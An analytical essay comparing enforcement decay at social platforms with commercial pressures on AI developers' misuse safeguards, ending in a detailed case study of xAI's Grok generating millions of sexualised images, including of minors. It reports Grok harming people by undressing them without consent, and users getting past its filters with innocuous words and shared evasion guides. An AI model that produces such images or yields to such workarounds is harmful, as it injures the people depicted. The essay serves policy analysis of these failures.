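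Meta announced its changes in January 2025 in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*, a statement by its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan. It replaced its fact-checking programme in the United States with notes written by users, and allowed more kinds of statements about immigration and gender. It also loosened enforcement by acting on less serious violations only after someone reported them, and by setting a higher confidence threshold for its automated systems to remove a post. The company said it would keep looking for serious violations, including fraud, so the announcement does not explain Meta's leniency towards scam ads.

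Meta justified this by saying it had been removing too much legitimate speech. Kaplan wrote that in December 2024 the company had removed millions of items a day, and that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. At 3 million removals a day, that would be 300,000 to 600,000 mistakes a day. Wrongful removals are a real problem, even if Meta also had political reasons to address them when it did. People lose jokes, news and political arguments, and many never appeal.

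Meta's later integrity reports show some of the results. The company said that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half in the first quarter of 2025 from the previous quarter. Meanwhile, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed both increases at least partly to people posting more of this material, and some of the rise in violent content to its efforts to make fewer mistakes.

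These increases amount to only a few extra views in every 10,000, but the relative rise in violent content was about 30% to 50%, which is a lot for one quarter. The fall in mistakes is less impressive than it sounds, because a company can halve its mistakes by removing half as much. By the third quarter of 2025, Meta estimated that more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. That is at best a modest improvement on Kaplan's estimate, so much of the reduction may have come from removing less.

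The reports are even less informative about hate speech, because the looser rules alone could lower Meta's measure of it unless the company relabels older samples, as Pinterest does.

Jackson concludes that state power may be the only force, short of a mass consumer movement, that can make the biggest companies behave better. He points to Brazil, where X complied after the Supreme Court threatened to ban it. He also warns that in many countries moderation has become a way to carry out a government's orders, and that platforms have accommodated leaders such as Narendra Modi and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. A state that can force a platform to remove scams can often force it to remove criticism too. Taiwan's rule reduces this danger because it covers paid ads and their buyers' identities, not opinions.

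### Fines in Europe and lawsuits in America

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide yearly turnover. It has issued three fines so far, which Jahangir (2026), in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, lists:

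| Company | Date | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| X | December 2025 | €120 million |
| Temu | May 2026 | €200 million |
| AliExpress | July 2026 | €550 million |

The AliExpress decision bears most directly on enforcement decay. According to datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10*, the Commission found that the company had not properly enforced its own penalties for traders who sold illegal products, nor properly checked whether it had enough staff to review suspicious ones. A regulator can now punish a large platform for failing to enforce a rule it has published. AliExpress called the decision disproportionate and said it invests heavily in safety.

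The X fine concerned transparency and the blue checkmarks that X sells. The Commission decided that the checkmarks deceive users and expose them to more scams and impersonation (Pingen, 2025, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). People had learned to read the checkmark as proof of identity before X let almost anyone buy one.

The European Commission has not yet reached a final decision in its case against Meta over scam ads. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) cites evidence from Meta's own first four annual risk assessments that the risk stayed largely unchanged. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million scam ads and 16 million accounts linked to scams in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Those totals show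 that Meta does a lot of enforcement, but not what share of scams it catches.

Meta's revenue exceeded $200 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine would be more than $12 billion. A fine that large could outweigh what Meta earns from risky ads in Europe, but according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 6% turnover fine*, the Commission's fines have so far been well below the limit. The process is also slow. The Commission opened its investigation in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings. A company that discounts a distant and uncertain fine has much less reason to change than Meta had in Taiwan, where it knew the fine for each ad in advance.

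A DSA decision, however, applies in all 27 EU countries, which leaves displaced ads fewer places to go. The Commission can also get results without a fine. In late November 2026 it accepted Meta's commitments to make illegal content simpler to report, according to *Brussels charges Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Stanciuc, 2026). Those reports may still not lead to removals, since Meta used to reject many valid ones.

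European regulators face political pressure too. EU Law Analysis (2025) expected the fine against X to affect the fast-deteriorating relations between the EU and the United States, because of Musk's influence in the Trump administration. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could get the company's Grok chatbot to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, regards the case against X over these images as the real test, arguing that if regulators cannot enforce the law over child abuse images, there is little hope of enforcing it over harms that people disagree about.

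In the United States, much of the pressure comes from lawsuits. The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, alleging that it profited from scams, and Rhode Island sued ten months later. Meta said it strongly disagreed with the Virgin Islands' allegations. Internal documents also show that the Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating Meta over ads for financial scams. But Section 230 gives Meta a defence it would not have against Taiwan's fines, and a lawsuit over past losses can take years to affect which ads the company accepts.

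### Appeals that platforms can ignore

The DSA also lets users take disputes to independent bodies. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services. It reviews whether a platform followed its own rules, not the rules themselves. It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report*.

When the centre could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. It disagreed with 52% of removals and 63% of decisions to leave content up. Platforms were therefore making both kinds of error, which supports both Meta's complaint about excessive removals and its critics' complaint about neglect.

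The 59% is not the platforms' overall error rate, because people mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong. Suppose a platform makes a million decisions and gets 98% right. If one in 100 people affected by a wrong decision appeals, and only one in 10,000 affected by a right one does, the appeals body will receive 200 wrong decisions and 98 right ones. It will disagree with the platform 67% of the time, even though the platform is wrong only 2% of the time. Three campaigning organisations also supplied more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,900 cases the centre reviewed, mostly about hate speech.

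The results on fraud are still worrying. The centre found that platforms had wrongly left up 36 of 45 suspected scams and wrongly removed 19 of 33 posts they had treated as fraud. If larger samples showed the same pattern, platforms would need more accurate systems and better-trained reviewers, because moving the threshold would not be enough.

Platforms can avoid this scrutiny by not sending the content. In more than 7,000 cases, most of them about suspended accounts, the centre received nothing to review and decided for the user by default. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible disputes about suspensions. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the content, but they lose little by not producing it, because the centre's decisions are not binding. The centre made more than 1,000 decisions for the three campaigning organisations and knows of only a handful that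 platforms carried out.

In March 2026, for example, users posted racist comments on Instagram about Black footballers after a match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. The centre reviewed 20 of the comments and found that all of them broke Meta's rules, but several stayed online.

### Closing the tools that researchers use

Outside researchers can detect enforcement decay only if they can collect the same kind of data before and after a change. Hickey and colleagues could do this for hate speech on X because they had access to its data feed, but X ended free access for researchers in 2023. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed journalists and researchers which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram, and replaced it with one that fewer people could use.

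Lost research access is hard to make up for later. Posts disappear when users or platforms delete them, so a researcher who gains access in 2027 cannot reconstruct what people saw in 2025. A platform that closes its tools to researchers may also look better than one that keeps them open, because researchers publish fewer studies of its failures. The public then has to rely on the company's own figures or wait for leaks.

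The DSA requires the largest platforms to give researchers access to public data. In October 2025, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* announced that TikTok and Meta were probably failing to do so. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta is in noncompliance*, the Commission thought Meta's burdensome application procedures may have left researchers with partial or unreliable data, which limits research into how much harmful content people see. Companies have to protect users' privacy, but privacy is a weaker reason to restrict information about ads and posts that are already public.

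X's advertising database was nearly useless. It took 200 seconds to respond to a search and delivered the results in separate spreadsheets. At that speed, the 7,392 searches that Bevendorff and colleagues used to study Google would take 17 days if run one at a time. They repeated the searches about every two weeks, so on X each round would still have been running when the next was due.

X has promised to make its ad database faster, show the full content of each ad and stop barring eligible researchers from scraping public data. The Commission approved X's plan in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). TikTok had already agreed to publish each ad in full within 24 hours of its release, along with information about who it targets, according to GRC Report's *Europe Begins Digital Services Act Enforcement with X Fine*.

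X also agreed to let researchers' software request ads directly from the database. If researchers can use this to download many ads and check a random sample, they will not have to rely on keyword searches. A company could then no longer improve its score by cleaning up the results of likely searches, as Meta did in Japan.

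## Do the same pressures act on AI developers?

Social networks mostly sell their users' attention, while AI developers mostly sell the use of a model. Developers enforce their rules for users, called misuse policies, through safeguards such as trained refusals, classifiers that check requests and answers, account monitoring, identity checks and bans. These safeguards can decay just as platform enforcement can, but developers have different reasons to let that happen because they earn money differently.

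### What abusive users bring in

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, earns revenue from advertising, consumer subscriptions, enterprise offerings and usage-based APIs, which let programmers connect their own software to a model, according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The table roughly compares these four sources.

| Source of revenue | Who pays | Income from abusive users | Main cost of safeguards |
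|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | Individuals, at a flat rate | Very small | Wrongful refusals |
| API | Software makers, by use | Small, but grows with use | Computing and delay |
| Enterprise contracts | Companies and public bodies | Almost none | Customers who object to monitoring |
| Chatbot advertising | Advertisers | Possibly large | Lost ad sales |

A scammer who advertises on Facebook pays more to reach more people, while one with a ChatGPT subscription pays the same fee however many people the messages fool. In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts linked to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, which had used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and police impersonation, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. If such an operation had 1,000 accounts at $20 a month each, it would pay OpenAI $240,000 a year. OpenAI's revenue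 was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to Landymore (2026), *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Meta, by contrast, projected that a tenth of its revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods.

This makes bans cheaper. In the earlier example, a company that cared only about money and bore a twentieth of the harm would never ban a customer worth $50. If the customer brought in $1 instead, the company would ban at 67% certainty.

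But a chatbot's developer may also bear a smaller share of the harm. In Liu and colleagues' model, platforms moderate because they fear driving away milder users. ChatGPT's users don't see what a scammer types, so that fear largely disappears.

API sales are more like advertising, because heavy users pay more. Many API customers also build apps for their own users. *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (Vykhrest, 2025) lists this division between developers and "deployers" among the complications of AI safety. If 1% of a popular app's users are criminals, an AI developer that cut off the app would also lose the income from the other 99%. The developer might hesitate to do that, as Meta did with the agencies behind its Chinese ads.

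### What safeguards cost

For most of an AI developer's business, the temptation to weaken enforcement therefore comes more from the cost of stopping abuse than from the income abuse brings in. A classifier has to check honest requests as well as dangerous ones. If a thorough check takes as much computing as the answer itself, running it on every request would double the computing bill. The developer could instead run a cheap check on every request, adding 0.5% to the bill, and run the thorough check on only the most suspicious 1%, adding another 1%. On a computing bill of $10 billion a year, the two checks would cost $150 million.

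These numbers are invented, but computing capacity is a real constraint. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed to buying about $800 billion of computing and will need more, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing for its stock market listing. A manager short of capacity could send only the most suspicious 0.5% of requests for the thorough check, and no honest customer would complain.

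Checks also take time. If a classifier has to read a whole answer before the user sees any of it, the user waits. If it checks the answer as the words appear, it may stop a harmful one only after the user has seen part of it.

Wrongful refusals are probably the drawback of enforcement that customers notice most. Suppose that 10,000 of a billion requests are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. It stops 9,500 dangerous requests and refuses about a million harmless ones, or about 105 for each dangerous request it stops. Many of those refusals would affect security engineers, biologists and others whose ordinary work resembles what the classifier is meant to block. Some of them work for large customers, and they can try a rival's model within minutes.

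### A safeguard that business customers rejected

Anthropic depends heavily on business customers. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated in June that these customers brought in 80% of Anthropic's revenue and that more than 1,000 of them paid over $1 million a year. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* estimated that enterprise customers and the coding tool Claude Code together bring in more than half of revenue. Very few of these customers are likely to be criminals, but their objections can still weaken a safeguard.

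Some businesses had "zero data retention" agreements, under which Anthropic did not keep their prompts or the model's answers. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped applying these agreements to its most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class. *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* says the company will keep prompts and answers from these models for 30 days for trust and safety purposes. The change did not affect consumer accounts, because Anthropic already kept their data for safety.

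*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that businesses objected that the rule made it hard to use the models with sensitive information. On September 1, Anthropic announced a replacement that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Until the new system was ready, eligible customers would get zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, two of the models covered by the June rule. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the system was due to arrive in phases from the autumn, and that by late November enterprise customers could keep prompts and answers on their own servers.

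With zero retention, a classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but it is much harder to connect requests over several days. That matters when an attacker splits a job into steps that look harmless one at a time. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, 2026), which granted the interim exemption, also warned that criminals were stealing business customers' credentials and that this was difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. So Anthropic gave up some monitoring that it considered important, at least for a few months.

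This was an announced reduction in enforcement, and it may be temporary. The technology news site The Stack reports that the new system still requires customers to store data that Anthropic's systems can check for misuse. If the system works as promised, it could protect customers' privacy and still catch attackers. Whether it does depends partly on how long customers keep the data and how much of it Anthropic's investigators can see.

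Mowshowitz lists the retention problem, unpopular models and a strong rival among the reasons Anthropic did worse than OpenAI in the third quarter. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45% that quarter, to $16.8 billion. But each 1% of revenue lost over retention would have cost $168 million a quarter, far more than Anthropic could plausibly earn from scammers' subscriptions.

### Advertising in chatbots

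AI developers resemble Meta most in chatbot advertising. In February, OpenAI (2026) began testing ads with logged-in American adults on its free tier and low-cost Go tier. It promised that ads would not influence answers.

By October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on ChatGPT, and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The number of advertisers was 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. ChatGPT therefore added an average of roughly 1,500 advertisers a day, any of whom could be a scammer.

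EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said ad revenue was running at $2 billion a year before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. The lower figure, about 4% of OpenAI's revenue, is a better guide because Cyber Monday is an unusually busy shopping day.

The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) asked whether the company's voluntary safeguards would hold once advertising became central to its business. Advertising isn't central yet, at 4%, but OpenAI has growing reasons to expand it. Landymore reports that OpenAI's total revenue was flat for two months and 20% below what it had hoped for, and that it had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the last quarter. Its spokesman responded by pointing to advertising's rapid growth.

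In January, OpenAI pledged to avoid ads around sensitive topics such as health and politics, according to Interaksyon, which reprinted the Sydney article. By August it was allowing some health and finance advertisers and had changed its advertising rules four times since March (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*). Admitting these advertisers loosens the policy but doesn't necessarily break the January pledge, because a health company can advertise to someone who is asking about running shoes. Still, dubious health products and fake investments were among Meta's worst problems, so OpenAI will need to check these advertisers carefully.

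Ads also give a company more reason to keep people talking. A subscriber on a flat fee costs more to serve with every extra message, while a free user who stays longer can see more ads. Ravi Iyer, who worked on moderation at Meta, argues in *AI Safety Meet Trust & Safety with Ravi Iyer and David Sullivan* (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer, 2025) that the "original sin of social media" was to assume that more use always means more value. Iyer expects chatbots that depend on use to flatter people and pretend to be their friend. Subscriptions don't remove this incentive, since frequent users are probably more likely to renew.

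### Does automation make staff matter less?

Most of Twitter's trust and safety workers were moderators. An AI developer can rely less on human reviewers because the model refuses many requests and classifiers check the rest. Losing them should therefore do less immediate damage than losing moderators does at a social network.

Losing the people who maintain the safeguards could do at least as much damage at an AI developer as at X. Someone has to find new tricks for evading the safeguards, retrain the classifiers and decide what the safeguards should block. Iyer says AI can make moderation more consistent, but people still have to decide what counts as harmful. He also doubts that hiring more moderators would solve platforms' problems, and thinks most trust and safety workers would agree. If he is right, headcount is a poor measure of safety at either kind of company.

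Investigations and appeals also need people. To break up an operation like the one in Poipet, someone has to judge whether many accounts belong to one network. Carozza and Nossel (2025) argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* that users should be able to object to a chatbot's answers and reach a human in cases of severe harm. They also want developers to bring in extra experts during wars and disasters. In late 2025, they found developers' written policies "paper-thin". OpenAI's guidelines ran to just over 1,000 words and Meta AI's to just over three pages, compared with about 80 pages of rules for Meta's social networks. A short policy leaves more to the judgement of staff and classifiers, so a developer can become more lenient without changing the policy.

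David Sullivan, who runs the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, thinks the separate teams at AI companies that work on catastrophic risks, on bias and accountability, and on trust and safety do not talk to each other enough. He also thinks some companies put too little into monitoring and enforcement because they hoped to get their models right from the start. If he is right, some AI enforcement may be weak because developers never built it up, rather than because it decayed.

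### Complacency or a race to loosen?

Google found that it could let search quality fall without losing revenue, but AI developers have less freedom to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic compete closely, and many customers can switch between their models more easily than they could leave a social network their friends use.

But competition may push developers to loosen their safeguards. Suppose a company with $50 billion in annual revenue adopts a strict safeguard and 2% of its business moves to a more permissive rival. It loses $1 billion a year. If all its rivals adopted the same safeguard, it would lose very little. Platforms face the same problem with advertiser verification.

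The retention dispute gives this argument some support. OpenAI offered business customers a similar arrangement about a month before Anthropic did, according to The Stack. But Anthropic was probably not just copying OpenAI, because it developed its system with more than 100 customers, which probably took longer than a month. Mowshowitz also reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow AI development on its own, because it thinks the whole industry would have to act together. That concerns the pace of research rather than misuse, but the reasoning is the same.

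The opposing argument is that customers want safe products. A bank doesn't want an AI agent that leaks its data or attacks other companies, and it may pay more for a developer it trusts. Anthropic has long presented itself as safety-focused, and Landymore says it dominates the enterprise market. This is weak evidence that safety attracts customers, because Anthropic's coding tools could explain its success just as well.

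Both arguments can be right about different safeguards. Competition should strengthen safeguards that protect the customer, such as limits on what an agent may do with the customer's files. It is more likely to weaken safeguards that mainly protect other people, such as monitoring for fraud or cyberattacks, because those people don't choose the product.

A company's structure can also help it resist market pressure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. Its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so outside investors can't easily force them to drop a costly safeguard. This protects the safeguard only as long as the founders want to keep it. Musk, whose control of X also let him ignore commercial pressure, cut its safety staff.

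### How misuse of a model differs from a bad post

Social networks mostly distribute what other people make, whereas a chatbot's output, including the images in which X's Grok undressed people, comes from the developer's own model. Carozza and Nossel report that legal experts largely agree Section 230 won't shield developers from liability for such output, so lawsuits could make developers bear more of the harm. Lawsuits are likely to work better for a family that can point to a harmful conversation than for a scam victim who never learns that a chatbot wrote the message.

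Developers can also fix some problems in the model itself. After finding a new kind of misuse, they can search stored conversations for other examples and retrain the model to refuse. But misuse can be hard to recognise, because a chatbot conversation may contain only a polite email to a stranger, while Facebook can check the scam ad, the page it links to and the complaints. Iyer also points to research suggesting that training a model not to use a capability often leaves the capability in place, so people can restore it.

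When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with a copy can retrain the model to remove its refusals and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor or ban them. The developer can't recall those copies, even if it fixes a later version, so the decision to release the weights matters more than any later change in enforcement.

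Average prevalence is also much less informative about the worst misuse of AI. Suppose people misuse a model a million times in one year, causing $100 of harm each time, or $100 million in total. The next year the developer halves this abuse, but one person uses the model in an attack that causes $1 billion of damage. Total harm rises more than tenfold even though prevalence falls by about half. Random samples would probably miss the attack. If one conversation in 10 million is that dangerous, a sample of 100,000 has about a 99% chance of containing no such conversation. Developers need tests that deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, even if they score well on everyday abuse.

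### What people from platform safety recommend

Vykhrest, who worked on safety at TikTok, thinks AI developers are repeating platforms' mistakes. Her advice includes designing for safety from the start, disclosing failures before they leak, and giving outside specialists real influence over decisions. She notes that platforms took years to set up a shared database of terrorist content, and she wants AI companies to start sharing sooner what they learn about new threats. She accepts that AI brings new problems because it can take actions as well as generate content.

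Carozza and Nossel, who sit on Meta's Oversight Board, draw a similar lesson about outside advice. Musk announced a diverse moderation body when he bought Twitter, then dissolved Twitter's existing advisory council two months later. They doubt that OpenAI's mental health council will do much better, because it is "non-binding" and all but one of its members are based in North America. They praise Meta for accepting outside oversight, but as board members they are hardly neutral.

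Sullivan and Iyer disagree about how much of this to write into law. Sullivan points out that chatbots fall somewhere between social media and search, and that a children's safety bill written for social media might not have covered them. A law could also reduce safety to a checklist that soon goes out of date. Iyer replies that some harmful patterns, such as chatbots that try to make friends with children, are already clear enough to act on.

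The comparison warrants caution for several reasons. These writers spend much of their time on chatbots that flatter users, mislead them or harm teenagers. Those are failures of the product itself, and they don't show that a developer has stopped enforcing its rules against misuse. People who spent their careers in trust and safety may also be inclined to apply its lessons too widely. The evidence about Meta includes internal documents that connect revenue to particular decisions, while the public knows about the retention dispute mostly from company announcements and the press.

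### How well each cause carries over

The ratings below compare incentives. A strong match means that the same pressure exists, not that a developer has given in to it.

| Cause at platforms | Closest AI counterpart | Strength of match |
|---|---|---|
| Scam advertisers bring in revenue | Advertisers in chatbots | Strong, but ads are still about 4% of OpenAI's revenue |
| Abusive posts hold attention | Chatbots that flatter people to keep them talking | Moderate, and stronger with ads |
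| Big accounts get special protection | Large business customers exempt from data retention | Moderate: the pressure comes mostly from honest customers |
| Companies lay off moderators | Fewer reviewers and investigators | Weak for routine requests, stronger for complex cases |
| Companies lose safety engineers | Loss of the people who update classifiers and retrain models | Strong in principle, with little direct evidence |
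| Dominance lets quality fall | A developer whose customers can't easily leave | Weak while rivals compete closely |
| Strict checks send honest advertisers to rivals | Refusals and monitoring send customers to rivals | Strong, with the retention dispute as partial evidence |
| Victims bear most of the harm | People outside the service suffer from fraud and attacks | Strong, though developers may face more legal liability |

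## Have AI developers' misuse rules and safeguards already weakened?

Some written rules have clearly weakened. Several leading developers now allow military uses they once banned, and four have weakened or dropped promises to pause if a model became too dangerous. There is much less evidence that any developer kept a rule but enforced it less over time. The closest parallel to the platforms' decay comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok posted millions of sexualised images on X within days.

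### How Grok flooded X

By about April 2025, anyone on X could tag the @Grok account under another person's photo and ask for changes, and Grok would post the result publicly. In July, xAI introduced a model that was better at keeping people's faces recognisable. Just before Christmas, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures across the site. These details come from an investigation by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026).

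xAI's acceptable use policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualisation of children, according to a CNN report by Gold, in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*. But the companies had been losing the people who might have enforced it. In November 2025 X reportedly laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety. Three xAI safety staff, including the head of product safety, announced that they were leaving in the weeks before the surge. One of Gold's anonymous sources said that Musk held a meeting at around that time and was "really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image generator.

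The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that Musk was also pressing staff to make Grok more popular and championed a measure called "user active seconds". The Post's sources said that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned managers that users could make sexual images of children or celebrities. According to heise online's *Sexualized deepfakes from Grok possibly calculated*, they also said that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people for most of the year, while OpenAI and others had several dozen. The Post and CNN probably counted different people, because three departures would have emptied a team that small.

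X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that they began investigating on December 28, the day the @Grok account apologised for an image of two young girls in sexualised attire. On December 31, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. From that day to January 8, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

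On January 6, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. Bier did not mention the images, and other news may have contributed to the surge. Still, a company that wanted more "user active seconds" had little commercial reason to turn off the feature that week.

X and xAI say they immediately started searching for violating images and removing them, but they did not introduce technical limits until January 8, eleven days after they began investigating. At the average rate for the period, each day of delay meant almost half a million more images, though many were harmless.

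On January 8 X restricted @Grok's image generation to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of images. xAI told the commissioner that it also stopped @Grok from making sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people that day. But *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* (Dupré, 2026) reports that paying users could still get @Grok to undress people in images. On January 14 X announced that it had now blocked edits that put real people in bikinis, which suggests that the earlier block was incomplete. Like Meta's penalty bids, charging for the feature discourages abuse but lets the company earn money from the abuse that remains.

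### How many of the images were sexualised?

Conger and colleagues at The New York Times analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted from January 1 to 7. One AI model identified pictures of women, another classified them as sexual or not, and people checked a selection. At least 41% of the images were sexualised images of women. Applying that share to the 4.4 million images Grok posted over nine days gives about 1.8 million. This estimate is cautious because it leaves out sexualised images of men. However, it assumes that the 525,000 images were typical of all nine days, and the article does not explain how the team chose them.

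The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group that Musk once sued, took a random sample of 20,000 images from December 29 to January 8. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH then scaled up to all 4.6 million images from those eleven days:

12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

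With a sample this large, sampling error could change the total by only about 30,000 either way. The definition of "sexualised" affects it far more. CCDH counted anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. It did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some people had asked for pictures of themselves, and Gold cites an analysis suggesting that the trend may have started with adult performers advertising their work. The 3 million is therefore a count of sexualised images, not of victims or of violations of xAI's rules.

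CCDH's estimate for sexualised images of children is less certain. It found 101 in the sample, which scales up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Labelling errors also matter more for something this rare. If the process wrongly flagged one image in 400, it would produce 50 false cases, half of the total. Even if the true number were a tenth of the estimate, it would still be more than 2,000 images.

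A third study, AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), helps reconcile the totals. It collected 20,000 images from December 25 to January 1. Of these, 53% showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people were women. This implies roughly 43% of the images showed women in minimal attire, close to the Times's 41%. Much of the gap between 1.8 million and 3 million therefore probably comes from differences in who and what each team counted.

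None of these studies measured how many people saw the images. They also don't give the share of sexualised images in the months before the surge, which would help show whether Grok's safeguards had weakened.

### What persisted after January

The limits reduced the problem on X. The Canadian commissioner reported that AI Forensics found the share of sampled images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from over half to nearly 10% by January 13–14. In March, X said that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half, but the commissioner objected that X had not given the original total.

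The limits covered public posts on X better than private use, where Conger and colleagues found that Grok's app and website still let users make sexual content. Nine reporters then tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), sometimes telling it that the people in the photos did not consent. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in one round and 29 of 43 in a later one, while OpenAI, Google and Meta systems refused comparable requests, according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*. The fall from 82% to 67% could be chance in a test this small, but the rival systems' refusals show that a safeguard against these requests was feasible.

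In June 2026, WIRED found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some may have been old images that xAI had failed to delete, but people were also openly sharing guides to evading the restrictions.

By then xAI had added tools to detect requests to remove clothing, improved its detection of minors and limited what non-paying users could generate. The commissioner accepted that these measures reduced the risk but found that the companies had not shown how well the measures worked. The companies refused to suspend the image tool but promised quarterly reports and independent audits until they had fully resolved the problem (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada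 investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes*, 2026).

xAI has also gone after users. In July it sued a man for using Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reports. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued the companies themselves, and say that the problem continues. The companies replied that such images have "no place on X or in Grok" and that the people who try to create them should be prosecuted.

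*Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. At that rate, 200,000 violations would cost $500 million. Clubic reports that SpaceX, which now owns X and xAI, told investors its legal exposure over Grok was more than €460 million. If courts impose penalties close to these sums, xAI will have a financial reason to enforce its rules, which Meta lacked in the case of scam ads.

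### Decay, or safeguards that xAI never built?

Virginia's attorney general alleges both that xAI "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to promote Grok and that it failed to implement adequate safeguards in the first place. Only the first allegation describes safeguards weakening. Lieff Cabraser (2026), a law firm suing on behalf of minors, goes further than the second, alleging that xAI deliberately designed Grok to create explicit content and instructed it to assume "good intent" when users wrote "teenage" or "girl". These are claims by parties to lawsuits, and xAI has not published a history of Grok's safeguards that would show whether they weakened.

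The Canadian investigation mostly supports the view that xAI never built good enough safeguards. Before December, xAI filtered both requests and outputs. Some filters looked for particular words, such as "child". Others compared images with databases of known abuse material, so they couldn't recognise a picture that Grok had just made. xAI's risk assessment also rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk. The assessment relied partly on limits on how much people could do without logging in, and did not consider that many users might ask for such images. xAI also didn't assess the @Grok account separately, though it was the only version of Grok that posted its pictures publicly by default.

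xAI blamed "adversarial users" who evaded its filters with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". Musk likewise said that "adversarial hacking" could make Grok misbehave and that he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Teens allege Musk’s Grok chatbot made sexual images of them as minors*. That denial leaves out children in underwear or bikinis. Some users certainly did look for tricks. But when AI Forensics examined 50,000 requests, it found that "put", "remove", "bikini" and "clothing" were common words, Gold reports. A safeguard that lets through a plain request to put a stranger in a bikini does not need a clever attacker to defeat it.

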